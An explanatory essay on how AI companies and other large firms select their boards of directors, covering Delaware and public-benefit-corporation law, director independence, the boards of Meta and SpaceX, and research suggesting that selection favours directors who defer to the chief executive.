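# How AI companies choose their boards of directors, and what that does to oversight

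## What a board of directors does and when it matters

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company or a nonprofit. The directors appoint the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approve the largest decisions. Most directors hold other jobs and give the board a small part of their time.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have legal structures that require directors to weigh a stated public purpose against investors' returns. Outsiders see little of what happens inside either company, so much of the oversight falls to a few directors. How well they do it may depend on how they were chosen.

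### Powers, votes and meetings

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document, or charter) provides otherwise. The bylaws (the corporation's internal rules) or the board determine how officers are chosen. In practice, the board appoints the chief executive and can remove them by an ordinary vote.

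A minority of a board's directors can be enough to make a decision. A valid meeting needs a quorum, which is a majority of all the directors, and a majority of those present decides. On a nine-member board, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive, unless the charter or bylaws require more. Directors can act without a meeting only if they all consent, so a divided board has to meet. A board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee of as few as one director, though a committee cannot change the bylaws.

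The chief executive runs the business between board meetings. In an interview that Elad Gil published as *Board and CEO transitions and other governance issues*, investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman said that a chief executive does not decide alone to sell the company, buy another one or put all its capital into a single project. Mergers and sales of a whole company usually need a shareholder vote as well.

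Karnofsky writes in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, an essay based on his experience as a director and grant-maker, that a nonprofit board typically meets every few months and that staff set much of its agenda. Company boards meet about as often. Directors therefore learn about the organisation mostly from the chief executive, whom they are supposed to judge. If engineers at an AI company find a serious fault in a new model two weeks before its release, the directors may first learn of it from the press unless the chief executive includes it in the meeting papers or an employee takes the risk of telling one of them.

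Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the corporation's officers or employees. It also protects them when they rely on reports from outside advisers, if the corporation selected them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the advisers' expertise. Without a rule like this, few people would agree to serve part-time. But the rule also means that a director who never looks beyond the reports usually runs little legal risk.

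### Whom directors answer to

All directors owe fiduciary duties, mainly to inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). The purpose of those duties, and who can remove a director who performs badly, depend on the kind of organisation.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its mission. Some nonprofits have voting members who elect the board, but many have a self-perpetuating board, meaning that only the sitting directors can elect and remove directors. A state attorney general can go to court over the misuse of charitable assets. This power is a check on unlawful conduct, but it doesn't let anyone outside the board replace directors who are merely passive or mistaken.

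At a startup that has raised money from venture capitalists (professional investors in young companies), the investors usually want board seats. The charter can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause. Investors can also bargain for consent rights, which require the company to get their permission for certain decisions. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes how lenders gained both kinds of rights at MPower Financing, a private company that lends to international students. MPower ran short of cash after a failed attempt to sell shares, and two existing lenders, which together held 25.5% of its common stock, supplied new money. In return they gained the right to designate seven directors, a majority of the board,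 and a veto over new debt, mergers, the size of the board, and the hiring and firing of management, so the board could not dismiss the chief executive without the lenders' consent.

A company listed on a stock exchange has many shareholders, who elect the directors. Holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director at any time without giving a reason, but if the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause by default. Some listed companies have a controlling shareholder, a person or entity with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. The Delaware Code's definition includes anyone with a majority of the votes. It can also include someone with as little as a third of the votes who has managerial authority and, in practice, as much power as a majority holder. If the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, the directors oversee someone who can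 replace them.

Cooley explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are both PBCs. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC.

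The balancing duty is broad, but few people can enforce it. Directors of a PBC owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue if directors neglect it. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

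Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, in a suit over a financing deal at MPower. The deal would let the lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the previous funding round, and raise their stake to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the three-member committee that had approved it. Had MPower been an ordinary company, the judge would have asked whether the committee tried to get the best price reasonably available, a standard known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. He held that this standard did not apply because PBC directors must balance three interests and so cannot be required to maximise one of them. He dismissed the claims under a provision of the PBC statute that protects decisions that are informed, disinterested and not ones that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment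 would approve".

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues add in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge thought the committee's process would probably have survived a stricter test. The ruling came at an early stage and on a narrow complaint, since the shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price. Even so, it suggests that directors have very wide discretion. If the directors of an AI company with this legal form delayed a profitable product to serve the stated purpose, or released it, a court would be slow to overturn either decision, so the outcome depends heavily on who the directors are.

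### What the law means by an independent director

An independent director is not an employee of the company and has no disqualifying financial tie to it. The term matters most at listed companies, because both large American exchanges require a majority of independent directors and leave each board to decide who qualifies. Under the *New York Stock Exchange Listed Company Manual*, the board must find that a director has "no material relationship with the listed company". Boards of Nasdaq-listed companies decide each year whether a director has a relationship that would interfere with independent judgment, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook, Chapter 10*.

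On paper, the New York Stock Exchange has a broad test for director independence. Charitable, private and family ties can all count as material, as can links with senior management, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook, Chapter 9*. But because the exchange is concerned with independence from management, even a large shareholding does not by itself stop a director from qualifying as independent, as CCBJ's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized* notes.

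In 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to challenge a director's independence in court. It amended the state's corporation law after complaints that judges' rulings on conflicts of interest were unpredictable and reports that large companies were thinking of leaving the state. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under exchange rules, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Under the same amendment, nomination by someone with a stake in a deal is not, on its own, evidence that a director is partial.

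The first decision under the new rule, *Ayers v. Foley*, came on 15 June 2026. A shareholder of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, challenged an equity award to the company's founder and chairman, arguing that the directors were too close to him to judge it. *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*, by Horvath, Siegel and Wang, lists the ties the shareholder alleged. Directors had served with the chairman on other boards, one had drawn fees from such service for a decade, and some had invested alongside him in sports teams, including the Vegas Golden Knights ice hockey club. The judge found these ties insufficient and required facts that were serious in kind rather than "a collection of trivial facts", as Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened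 Presumption*.

This approach is defensible, because experienced business people tend to know one another, and a rule that counted every acquaintance as a conflict would expose many ordinary decisions to lawsuits. *Ayers* also settled only whether the shareholder had alleged enough to proceed with that claim. The judge made no finding about how freely the directors spoke to the chairman in private. But the case shows that a director can count as legally independent despite long association, shared investments and gratitude for a seat.

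Stock exchanges' definitions of independence don't cover temperament. An independent director may be agreeable, meaning disposed to go along with the chief executive and colleagues and to avoid open conflict. An employee or founder on the board, whom no exchange would call independent, may object most forcefully.

### Advising and monitoring

Directors advise the chief executive and monitor management, which are rather different jobs. As advisers, they offer experience, introductions and a second opinion. Their job as monitors is to check what management is doing, judge the chief executive's performance and step in if they have to.

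Hoffman mainly emphasizes the board's role in giving advice. He describes the board as a team that works with the chief executive and brings in people the company could never hire, not only "as judge and jury". He says directors should bring something useful to each meeting and phrase suggestions as questions, because a careless remark from a director can upset a company's priorities. In a podcast episode, *Build a better board*, he compares the board to the co-driver in a rally car, with the chief executive at the wheel.

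He describes monitoring in terms of traffic lights. At green, the chief executive makes the decisions and the board advises, although they should still talk before very large steps such as selling the company. At yellow, the directors have real doubts about whether the chief executive should stay. They should agree that they are in yellow, set a time limit, and agree what would move them back to green or on to red. At red, they have concluded that the company needs a new chief executive and only have to decide how to make the change. The outgoing chief executive might help search for a successor, or a replacement might start the same day.

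Hoffman is most critical of directors who handle green and yellow badly. Some give instructions when they should advise. Others leave a chief executive in yellow indefinitely, which hampers the company without settling anything. This is a large part of the case for cooperative boards. A healthy company may spend years at green, and a director who treats each meeting as a trial does harm during that time. A chief executive who expects a hostile reception also has a reason to tell the board less.

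Boards are rarely at red, but the decision they make there can matter more than everything they did in the years before. Hoffman's advice on choosing directors, however, is almost entirely about green. He asks whether the chief executive would want to spend an hour or two a week with the candidate on the company's hardest problems, and he warns that even a good director who pulls in a different direction can break the team. These are sensible tests for an adviser, but they are much less useful for judging whether the same person would vote to dismiss a chief executive who trusts them. Hoffman is also generalising from startups, where keeping the wrong chief executive usually means a failed investment. At a company whose products could injure people who never invested in it, a board that stays at green too long may do wider damage.

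### The four parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is a board's ability to learn what management is doing, judge it independently, and stop or replace management if needed. It depends on the board's information, expertise, willingness to object, and power to enforce its decisions. A board that is weak in any one of these can fail at oversight even if it is strong in the other three.

A board's oversight depends on what information reaches the directors and how much of it comes by routes the chief executive does not control. Private conversations with staff, outside auditors, and sessions without management can provide such routes. Directors also need expertise to use the information. A director who receives the results of a model's safety tests needs to know whether the tests were hard enough, or needs an adviser from outside management who can explain them.

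A board can have the legal authority to make a decision but lack the power to make it last. Three votes out of nine may be enough to dismiss a chief executive, but others may be able to block or reverse the dismissal. Investors may have a contractual veto or may refuse to provide more money. A controlling shareholder can remove the directors, and employees can threaten to leave. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but he returned within days.

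Willingness to object is the hardest of the four to observe in advance. A candidate's employment history and shareholdings are on record, and a company can buy expert advice or write reporting lines into its rules, but a CV doesn't show whether someone will tell a colleague of several years that he has to go. Ordinary board service reveals little about this either, because reluctance to object will, in Karnofsky's estimate, "seem fine more than 90% of the time". Directors judged by how well they fit in during ordinary times may not act in the rare case that needs it.

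## Who appoints directors and how candidates are found

A person usually joins a board in two stages. A small group finds and discusses candidates in private, and then the people with the legal power to appoint directors hold a vote, which is rarely contested. Meta's proxy statement, *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), lists twelve nominees for twelve seats at its May 2026 annual meeting. Most of the choosing therefore happens in the private stage, where someone can drop a candidate without giving a reason.

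### From a vacancy to a vote

A seat opens when a director leaves or the board creates a new one. Delaware law lets the remaining directors fill it themselves unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, and they can also leave it empty. When two of Meta's directors retired in May 2026, the board reduced its size from fourteen to twelve.

Sometimes a company looks for a new director because an outside rule requires one. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. It planned to list with only two members on its audit committee, and Nasdaq's rules gave it a year to find a third, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX gave the place to Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist, within days of the listing, according to Gibson's *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board* (2026).

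The chair or the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, decides what sort of person to look for. They often ask for expertise in finance or law. Julia and Ozzie interviewed directors and staff for a guide to boards in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. They describe a choice between professional skills and commitment to the organisation's mission. The criteria exclude people before anyone has considered them by name. An AI company that asks for experience running a large business rules out nearly every safety researcher, and one that asks for technical knowledge of AI models rules out most retired executives.

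Candidates are suggested by directors, the chief executive, investors and sometimes a search firm that the organisation pays to find them. Meta's nominating committee considers suggestions from directors, shareholders, management and others. Any of these people can leave someone out without anyone else knowing. A search firm can reach people the directors have never met, but the board sees only the firm's shortlist. The firm hopes for more work from the same client, so it has some reason to leave out anyone the chief executive would find difficult.

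The chair, some committee members and usually the chief executive meet the people on the shortlist. Any of them can end a candidacy with a mild remark about fit. Hoffman's test, whether the chief executive would want to work closely with the candidate, in effect lets the chief executive veto someone who would later judge the chief executive's work. Lawyers also check for conflicts of interest and past misconduct. If they find a serious problem, the committee has a reason it could give for rejecting the candidate, though it seldom has to give one.

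Major funders may also have a say in appointments. An investor may have a contractual veto. A nonprofit's main donor can have influence without a contract. Julia and Ozzie point out that a funder that supplies most of the money could force a change of leadership by threatening to withdraw it. Such a donor could probably also stop an appointment just by telling the board it had doubts.

The board's vote on a candidate is often the only step that leaves a formal record. A director who opposes the candidate then has to do so in front of colleagues, so most rejections probably happen earlier.

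Some of the best-known evidence on chief executives' part in this process dates from the 1990s. Shivdasani and Yermack's *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999) found that large American companies appointed fewer independent outsiders, and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. Investors also reacted less favourably to the appointment of an independent director when the chief executive had been involved. These are correlations, and a powerful chief executive may get both a place on the committee and friendlier directors. Nasdaq now generally requires independent directors to handle nominations, which keeps the chief executive off the committee but doesn't stop them from suggesting or meeting candidates.

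### Recruiting through people the board knows

Boards often appoint people who have professional ties to their current directors. *Director Appointments: It Is Who You Know* (Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, 2022) examined 9,801 appointments between 2003 and 2014. Of the new directors, 69% had such ties, compared with only 13% of potential candidates. These ties aren't necessarily close, though, and the most capable candidates probably know more directors than other candidates do.

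Directors have good reasons to start a search with people they know. A new member will see confidential plans and may be hard to remove. A colleague who has watched the candidate deal with a failing project knows things that an interview would miss. The search may also need to stay secret, because an advertisement could reveal that a director is leaving or that the company plans to enter a new business. Few people understand how companies train and test the largest AI models, and many of those who do have worked for or invested in one of those companies.

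Recruiting through directors' contacts narrows the board, because those contacts tend to have had similar careers and may overlook the same problems. A new director may also feel grateful to the person who proposed them or expect to meet that person on other boards. Julia and Ozzie describe further problems in small communities, where one person may hold roles at several organisations. Others may hesitate to criticise someone who could later hire or fund them. A scandal at one organisation can spread to the others, and the person owes loyalty to organisations whose interests may conflict.

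### Nonprofit boards that elect themselves

A self-perpetuating board finds and elects its own new members. OpenAI began with a nonprofit board of this kind. On a board of seven, four directors who want the same kind of colleague can fill each vacancy with such a person, and may eventually fill the other three seats this way as they open. This structure can also protect an organization's mission, because nobody can buy control of the board.

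Many nonprofits struggle to fill their board seats. In Ostrower's survey of more than 5,100 American nonprofits, *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Urban Institute, 2007), about 70% said that it was difficult to find board members, and 20% said that it was very difficult. A board that has trouble finding anyone willing to serve is unlikely to be choosy about whether candidates will challenge the chief executive. OpenAI, however, is much larger and better known than most nonprofits and can attract prominent people.

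Julia and Ozzie also found that a shortage of suitable and willing people was a main bottleneck. Organisations told them they wanted to look beyond the usual candidates, but people with weaker ties to effective altruism were less willing to give the time. Most organisations spend less time recruiting a director than hiring an employee. Julia and Ozzie think this probably makes sense, since an employee will work many more hours, but that effective altruism organisations may still spend too little time on recruiting directors. They suggest that a director should give at least two hours a month once an organisation has about five full-time staff, and perhaps much more in a crisis. American nonprofits can legally pay directors but seldom do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, began paying its directors in the hope that this would let busy people do more.

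Julia and Ozzie recommend fixed terms, so that a board has to decide whether to keep each director instead of renewing by default. This makes it easier to part with a director who has lost interest, but possibly also with one who asks awkward questions, because the board can let the term expire without accusing the director of anything.

Some funders choose directors more openly, by taking seats themselves. The Ford Foundation often has a staff member on the boards of organisations it supports. At Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and Britain, current or former staff of one funder, Open Philanthropy, held a large share of the seats. A funder on the board can see how the organisation works and may give money it would otherwise withhold. But staff and other directors may speak less frankly because they don't want to look bad in front of the funder. In their guide,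 Julia and Ozzie consider dependence on a single funder a greater risk than the seat itself. That seems right, since a funder can threaten to stop giving whether or not it has a vote. The guide draws on conversations and their own experience, so it describes how such problems arise but not how common they are.

### Startup boards shared by founders and investors

Founders usually give up board seats as they raise money. One common arrangement has five seats: two for the founders, two for the investors and one for an outsider both sides accept. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2020) tracks the boards of venture-backed startups. At the typical company, founders controlled the board at first. Independent directors joined after the second financing round and held the deciding vote between founders and investors. Investors gained control in later rounds, and the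 independent directors then acted more as advisers than as mediators.

Founders and investors may both benefit from giving an outside director the deciding vote, as Broughman argues in *Independent Directors and Shared Board Control in Venture Finance* (2013). Investors who controlled the board might force an early sale that repaid them and left the founders with little, while founders who controlled it might refuse a good offer because they would lose their jobs. If neither side has a majority, each has to make a proposal that a neutral person could support.

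The arrangement works only if the outsider is neutral. Founders and investors can each reject a candidate, so neither side can easily install an open ally. But a venture capitalist sits on many boards over a career and can recommend a helpful outsider for another seat, while most founders have only one board to offer. An outsider who wants more board seats therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the investors.

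An investor can keep a board seat long after the early funding rounds. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections* traces Google executive Donald Harrison's seat on SpaceX's board to Google's 2015 investment in the company. Harrison kept the seat until November 2026.

### Companies with a controlling shareholder

Founders often keep control of a company after it lists by holding a class of shares with extra votes. In 2025, 41% of the companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's planned structure is unusual because a trust elects most of the company's directors, while the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes for the rest.

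Nasdaq relaxes its rules for a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and people who are not independent can help choose nominees.

Founders often defend this control as protection from short-term pressure. Meta's board argues that the company's share structure lets directors and management focus on the long term. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that offer some support. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed them by 2.4 points. But investors may accept weak voting rights only from companies that already look strong, so the share structure may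 not explain the difference. Share returns are also a poor measure of how well a board protects people outside the company.

### Meta's board

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder. Investors seeking equal voting rights put his share of the votes above 61% and his economic interest at 14%, in a proposal on PRI's page *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

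In October 2026, a group of Chan Zuckerberg holding companies approved a new charter for Meta by written consent. They held about 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve it without any other shareholder, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). The charter creates a class of non-voting shares that Meta can use to raise money and pay employees from January 2027. Meta can therefore issue more shares without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes. A special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change.

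Independent directors at Meta have more formal control over nominations than Nasdaq requires. The board cannot nominate anyone the nominating committee has not recommended, and the committee consists of Peggy Alford, John Elkann, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu. They could refuse a candidate Zuckerberg wanted, but every director stands for election each year and his votes decide the result, so he could vote out those who refused.

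These rules would change if the Class B shares, which carry extra votes and give Zuckerberg his control, fell below half of the total vote. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, and only the board could fill vacancies, which would make the directors in office at that point harder to replace.

Meta gives the following details of the twelve nominees for the May 2026 meeting. The last column lists nominees' links to Zuckerberg or Meta, including business dealings that the board considered when it judged their independence.

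| Director | Joined | Main position | Links to Zuckerberg or Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2004 | Chief executive, Meta | Controlling shareholder |
| Marc Andreessen | 2008 | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | Meta bought a company in which his firm had a stake |
| Peggy Alford | 2019 | Chief financial officer, eBay | Former finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative; eBay buys advertising |
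| Andrew Houston | 2020 | Chief executive, Dropbox | Dropbox buys advertising and stores data for Meta |
| Nancy Killefer | 2020 | Retired senior partner, McKinsey | None listed |
| Robert Kimmitt | 2020 | Senior counsel, WilmerHale | His law firm works for Meta |
| Tony Xu | 2022 | Chief executive, DoorDash | DoorDash buys advertising |
| John Arnold | 2024 | Co-chair, Arnold Ventures | None listed |
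| John Elkann | 2024 | Chief executive, Exor | Stellantis, which he chairs, buys advertising |
| Charles Songhurst | 2024 | Technology investor | Former member of the Meta Advisory Group |
| Dana White | 2024 | Chief executive, Ultimate Fighting Championship | His company buys advertising and has a sponsorship deal with Meta |
| Patrick Collison | 2025 | Chief executive, Stripe | Former member of the Meta Advisory Group; Stripe buys advertising and processes payments for Meta |

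Meta's board found every director except Zuckerberg independent. Many of the directors' business links to Meta are ordinary, since many companies advertise on its services, but some are larger. Meta paid Broadcom, a chip company, about $2.3 billion in 2025. The board also counted Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who was a Meta director until May 2026, as independent.

All eleven are co-opted directors, meaning that they joined after the current chief executive took office. Because Zuckerberg has run the company since 2004, how some of them reached the board is more informative than that label. Alford worked for Zuckerberg and his wife's philanthropic organisation until 2019, the year she joined the board. Songhurst and Collison each served on a Meta advisory group first. An advisory role lets a company see how useful someone is before offering them a seat, but it also lets the chief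 executive find out whether that person is easy to work with. Dina Powell McCormick moved in the opposite direction, from director in 2025 to adviser, and then became Meta's president and vice chairman in 2026.

Meta's independent directors have some ways to act together. They meet without management at every regular board meeting, and Kimmitt, as lead independent director, can call special meetings and put items on the agenda. They also evaluate Zuckerberg's performance each year.

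Other shareholders have little influence over who joins the board. At Meta's May 2026 meeting, shareholders rejected several proposals from outside investors, according to Barchart (2026). One proposal on the ballot was for Meta to publish voting results separately for each class of shares, which would have made it easier to see how many ordinary investors supported each director. The board opposed it, saying Meta's existing disclosures were sufficient.

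### SpaceX's board

SpaceX's charter sets out Musk's control in more detail. Fortune (2026) reports that he had 85% of the votes before the company listed. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five seats on a board of eight or nine. All shareholders together elect the rest, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on directors do not apply to it.

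Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or its leadership, and he owns most of those shares, so the other directors could not vote him out as chairman. In January 2026 the board granted him another billion Class B shares. He can already vote them, but he will fully own them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. In March he received another 302 million on different conditions, also with immediate voting rights.

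The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to the company before the listing. It pointed out that Class B holders would keep the right to elect and remove 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share existed (CII, 2026). Class A shareholders who dislike a director can do little except sell their shares.

SpaceX uses Nasdaq's exemption for nominations. In its June filing, it planned a compensation and nominating committee that would both recommend directors and oversee Musk's pay. Its three members would be Ira Ehrenpreis, Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek. The board had found Ehrenpreis and Nosek independent but did not include Gracias in that finding.

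The directors' backgrounds below come mainly from SpaceX. Botha's come from 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX扩大董事会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC story.

| Director | Joined | Main position | Links to Musk or SpaceX | Counted as independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | 2002 | Chief executive, SpaceX | Controlling shareholder | No |
| Luke Nosek | 2008 | Managing partner, Gigafund | Co-founded PayPal, as Musk did | Yes |
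| Gwynne Shotwell | 2009 | President, SpaceX | SpaceX executive since 2002 | No |
| Steve Jurvetson | 2009 | Co-founder, Future Ventures | Tesla director, 2009–2020 | Yes |
| Antonio Gracias | 2010 | Chief executive, Valor | Tesla director, 2007–2021; director of two other Musk companies | No |
| Donald Harrison (left November 2026) | 2015 | Executive, Google | Google is an investor in SpaceX | Yes |
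| Ira Ehrenpreis | February 2026 | Managing member, DBL Partners | Tesla director | Yes |
| Randy Glein | February 2026 | Managing partner, DFJ Growth | SpaceX board observer from 2009 | Yes |
| Roelof Botha | June 2026 | Adviser, Sequoia Capital | Musk recruited him to PayPal in 2000; Sequoia has backed several Musk companies | Yes |

Everyone else on this list joined after Musk became chief executive, and most have known him or his companies for a decade or more. Glein attended meetings as a non-voting board observer for about sixteen years before he became a director. These directors have seen SpaceX through failures as well as successes, and a newcomer would need years to learn as much about it. But few of them were strangers to Musk when they joined the board. SpaceX paid its non-employee directors nothing for their board service in 2025, so they have little to gain from fees.

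Harrison's position was different because his employer, Google, had its own interests to protect. Google's parent, Alphabet, is SpaceX's second-largest shareholder after Musk, but its Gemini models compete with SpaceX's Grok. Harrison resigned on 4 November 2026. According to CNA's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board*, SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company, while Musk said there were too many conflicts of interest with Alphabet. The two explanations are compatible. The board lost the only director who worked for a large outside shareholder with a competing AI business.

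He left while SpaceX and Tesla, which Musk also runs, were considering a merger. Hindustan Times reports that each company had formed a special committee of independent directors to examine it, but that Musk had not said who was on them. Five directors whom SpaceX considers independent remained. Ehrenpreis also sat on Tesla's board, and Jurvetson had done so until 2020. Nosek and Botha knew Musk from PayPal, and Glein had attended SpaceX's meetings since 2009. These ties don't show how any of them would judge a merger, but SpaceX could only draw its committee from these five unless it appointed a new director.

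## Why selection may favour agreeable people

Many nonprofits choose directors for qualities that have little to do with oversight. In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky lists three that he often saw them look for: a good reputation, an ability to raise money, and expertise in one subject. A famous director can make donors take an organisation more seriously, and a director who knows employment law may spot a problem early. But Karnofsky thinks famous people often have little time for the job and many want to avoid conflict. A nonprofit can also hire experts, so he thinks it needs one on the board mainly when the directors could not judge the chief executive without that knowledge, which may well be true at an AI company.

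Karnofsky's test is whether a director would get the chief executive replaced when that would be good for the mission, and leave them alone when it wouldn't. Agreeable directors may fail the first half of the test, while people who are comfortable only when objecting may fail the second, and Karnofsky would keep them off the board too. He often saw one bad combination, in which a director took little interest in the organisation but cared a lot about staying on good terms with the chief executive and the other directors.

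If Karnofsky's 90% estimate is right, boards have few chances to learn from a bad choice. A director can serve for six years and leave with everyone's thanks without ever being tested. The board may then look for a similar successor.

The essay contains no data. When he wrote it, Karnofsky sat on four boards besides that of Open Philanthropy, the funder he helped to found. He formed more than half of his views by dealing with the boards of organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, which he does not name. He had no experience of company boards and guesses that about half of what he says applies to them. He also has ties to OpenAI, whose board he sat on from 2017 to 2021, and to Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife and whose staff he joined in 2025.

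Economists and sociologists have studied several ways selection could favour agreeable people. Nearly all of their evidence comes from large American companies, and much of it is more than twenty years old.

### Bargaining over a vacancy

Chief executives can influence the choice of directors even when they are not on the nominating committee, because the board wants to keep a good chief executive. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models each vacancy as a negotiation, open or tacit, between the chief executive and the sitting directors. The chief executive wants a new director who will monitor less, and has more bargaining power when the directors think he or she is more able than the possible replacements.

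The directors revise that estimate as results come in. After several good years, the chief executive is hard to replace and can get a sympathetic director appointed. After a bad year, the directors can insist on someone tougher, because they would lose less if the chief executive left. Hermalin and Weisbach argue that boards can still effectively monitor the chief executives who help to choose them, because a chief executive who performs badly loses influence over the board.

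When a company is doing well, a founder whom investors and employees consider irreplaceable can press for friendly directors at every vacancy. Even strong-minded sitting directors may agree, because giving up some independence to keep an exceptional chief executive may be worthwhile for the company at the time. This creates a problem for oversight later, because directors usually serve for years and the friendly ones may still hold most of the seats when the company is no longer doing well.

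In a later survey of the research, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), Hermalin and Weisbach concluded that boards appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. A board's make-up also correlated with its decisions about replacing the chief executive, but not with the company's performance. The choice of directors may still matter to performance. If successful chief executives get friendly boards, those companies may do well for reasons unrelated to their directors, and a simple comparison would hide any harm the friendly boards do.

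It is hard to tell how often chief executives suggest new directors. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, used an American disclosure rule from 2003 to find out who had first recommended new independent directors. Where companies gave the source, search firms had recommended 44% of them, sitting independent directors 30%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. But companies gave no source for 74% of the new directors, so executives' true share could be much higher or lower.

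### Similarity and flattery

People tend to be comfortable with candidates who resemble them. In *Who Shall Govern?*, Westphal and Zajac (1995) studied 413 of the largest American companies from 1986 to 1991. They found that new directors tended to be demographically similar to whichever was more powerful, the chief executive or the existing board. Companies whose directors were more like the chief executive also tended to give the chief executive a more generous pay contract.

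So a powerful board doesn't necessarily choose a wider range of people, and may just replace the chief executive's preferences with its own. But demographic similarity is only a rough guide to sympathy and a poor one to temperament. Two people of the same age and education can disagree fiercely, and an old friend may be the only person who can tell a chief executive to resign. Karnofsky writes that a founder should trust the two or three people they typically put on a new nonprofit's board in the sense of "you'd fire me if it were the right thing to do", not in the sense that they will always be supportive.

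Candidates can also make themselves agreeable. Westphal and Stern (2006), in *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, studied ingratiation, meaning flattery, favours and agreeing with someone's opinions. In January 2000 they surveyed senior managers below the chief executive at large American companies and got usable answers from 1,012. Thirteen questions covered how the managers treated their own chief executive, including compliments and personal favours. Four of these were about dissent, such as how often the manager had challenged the chief executive's view on strategy, and Westphal and Stern counted a lack of challenge as ingratiation. To check the answers, they asked the chief executives similar questions about 416 of the managers, and the two accounts matched closely.

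They then looked at which managers without an outside board seat got one in the next two years. Compared with a manager whose behaviour was average, one who over a year challenged the chief executive one fewer time, complimented him two more times and did him one more personal favour was 64% more likely to join a board on which the chief executive sat. About 9% of the possible pairings of manager and board led to an appointment, so a 64% increase would raise the chance from roughly 9% to 15%.

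Several details suggest that ingratiation helped managers win appointments by earning the chief executive's goodwill. The researchers took account of friendship, management experience and self-promotion. Members of nominating committees reported whom chief executives had recommended, and those recommendations largely explained the link between ingratiation and appointments. Ingratiation made no significant difference at companies to which the chief executive had no connection. If the managers who flattered were simply better candidates, it might have made a difference there too. The study was not an experiment, however, so managers who were pleasant to work with may have had other merits that the researchers didn't measure.

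The habit of ingratiation also seemed to carry over to the new board. Among 226 managers who served as outside directors, those who had ingratiated themselves more with their own chief executive also tended to do so more with the other company's chief executive two years later. The correlation was 0.42, which is substantial but allows many exceptions.

Ingratiation mattered more for women, members of ethnic minorities and managers without some of the usual marks of an elite background, such as a degree from a top college. Westphal and Stern concluded that a board can become more diverse without becoming more willing to object. Companies often hope that directors with unusual backgrounds will question a board's habits, but such people may have had to be especially deferential to get a seat.

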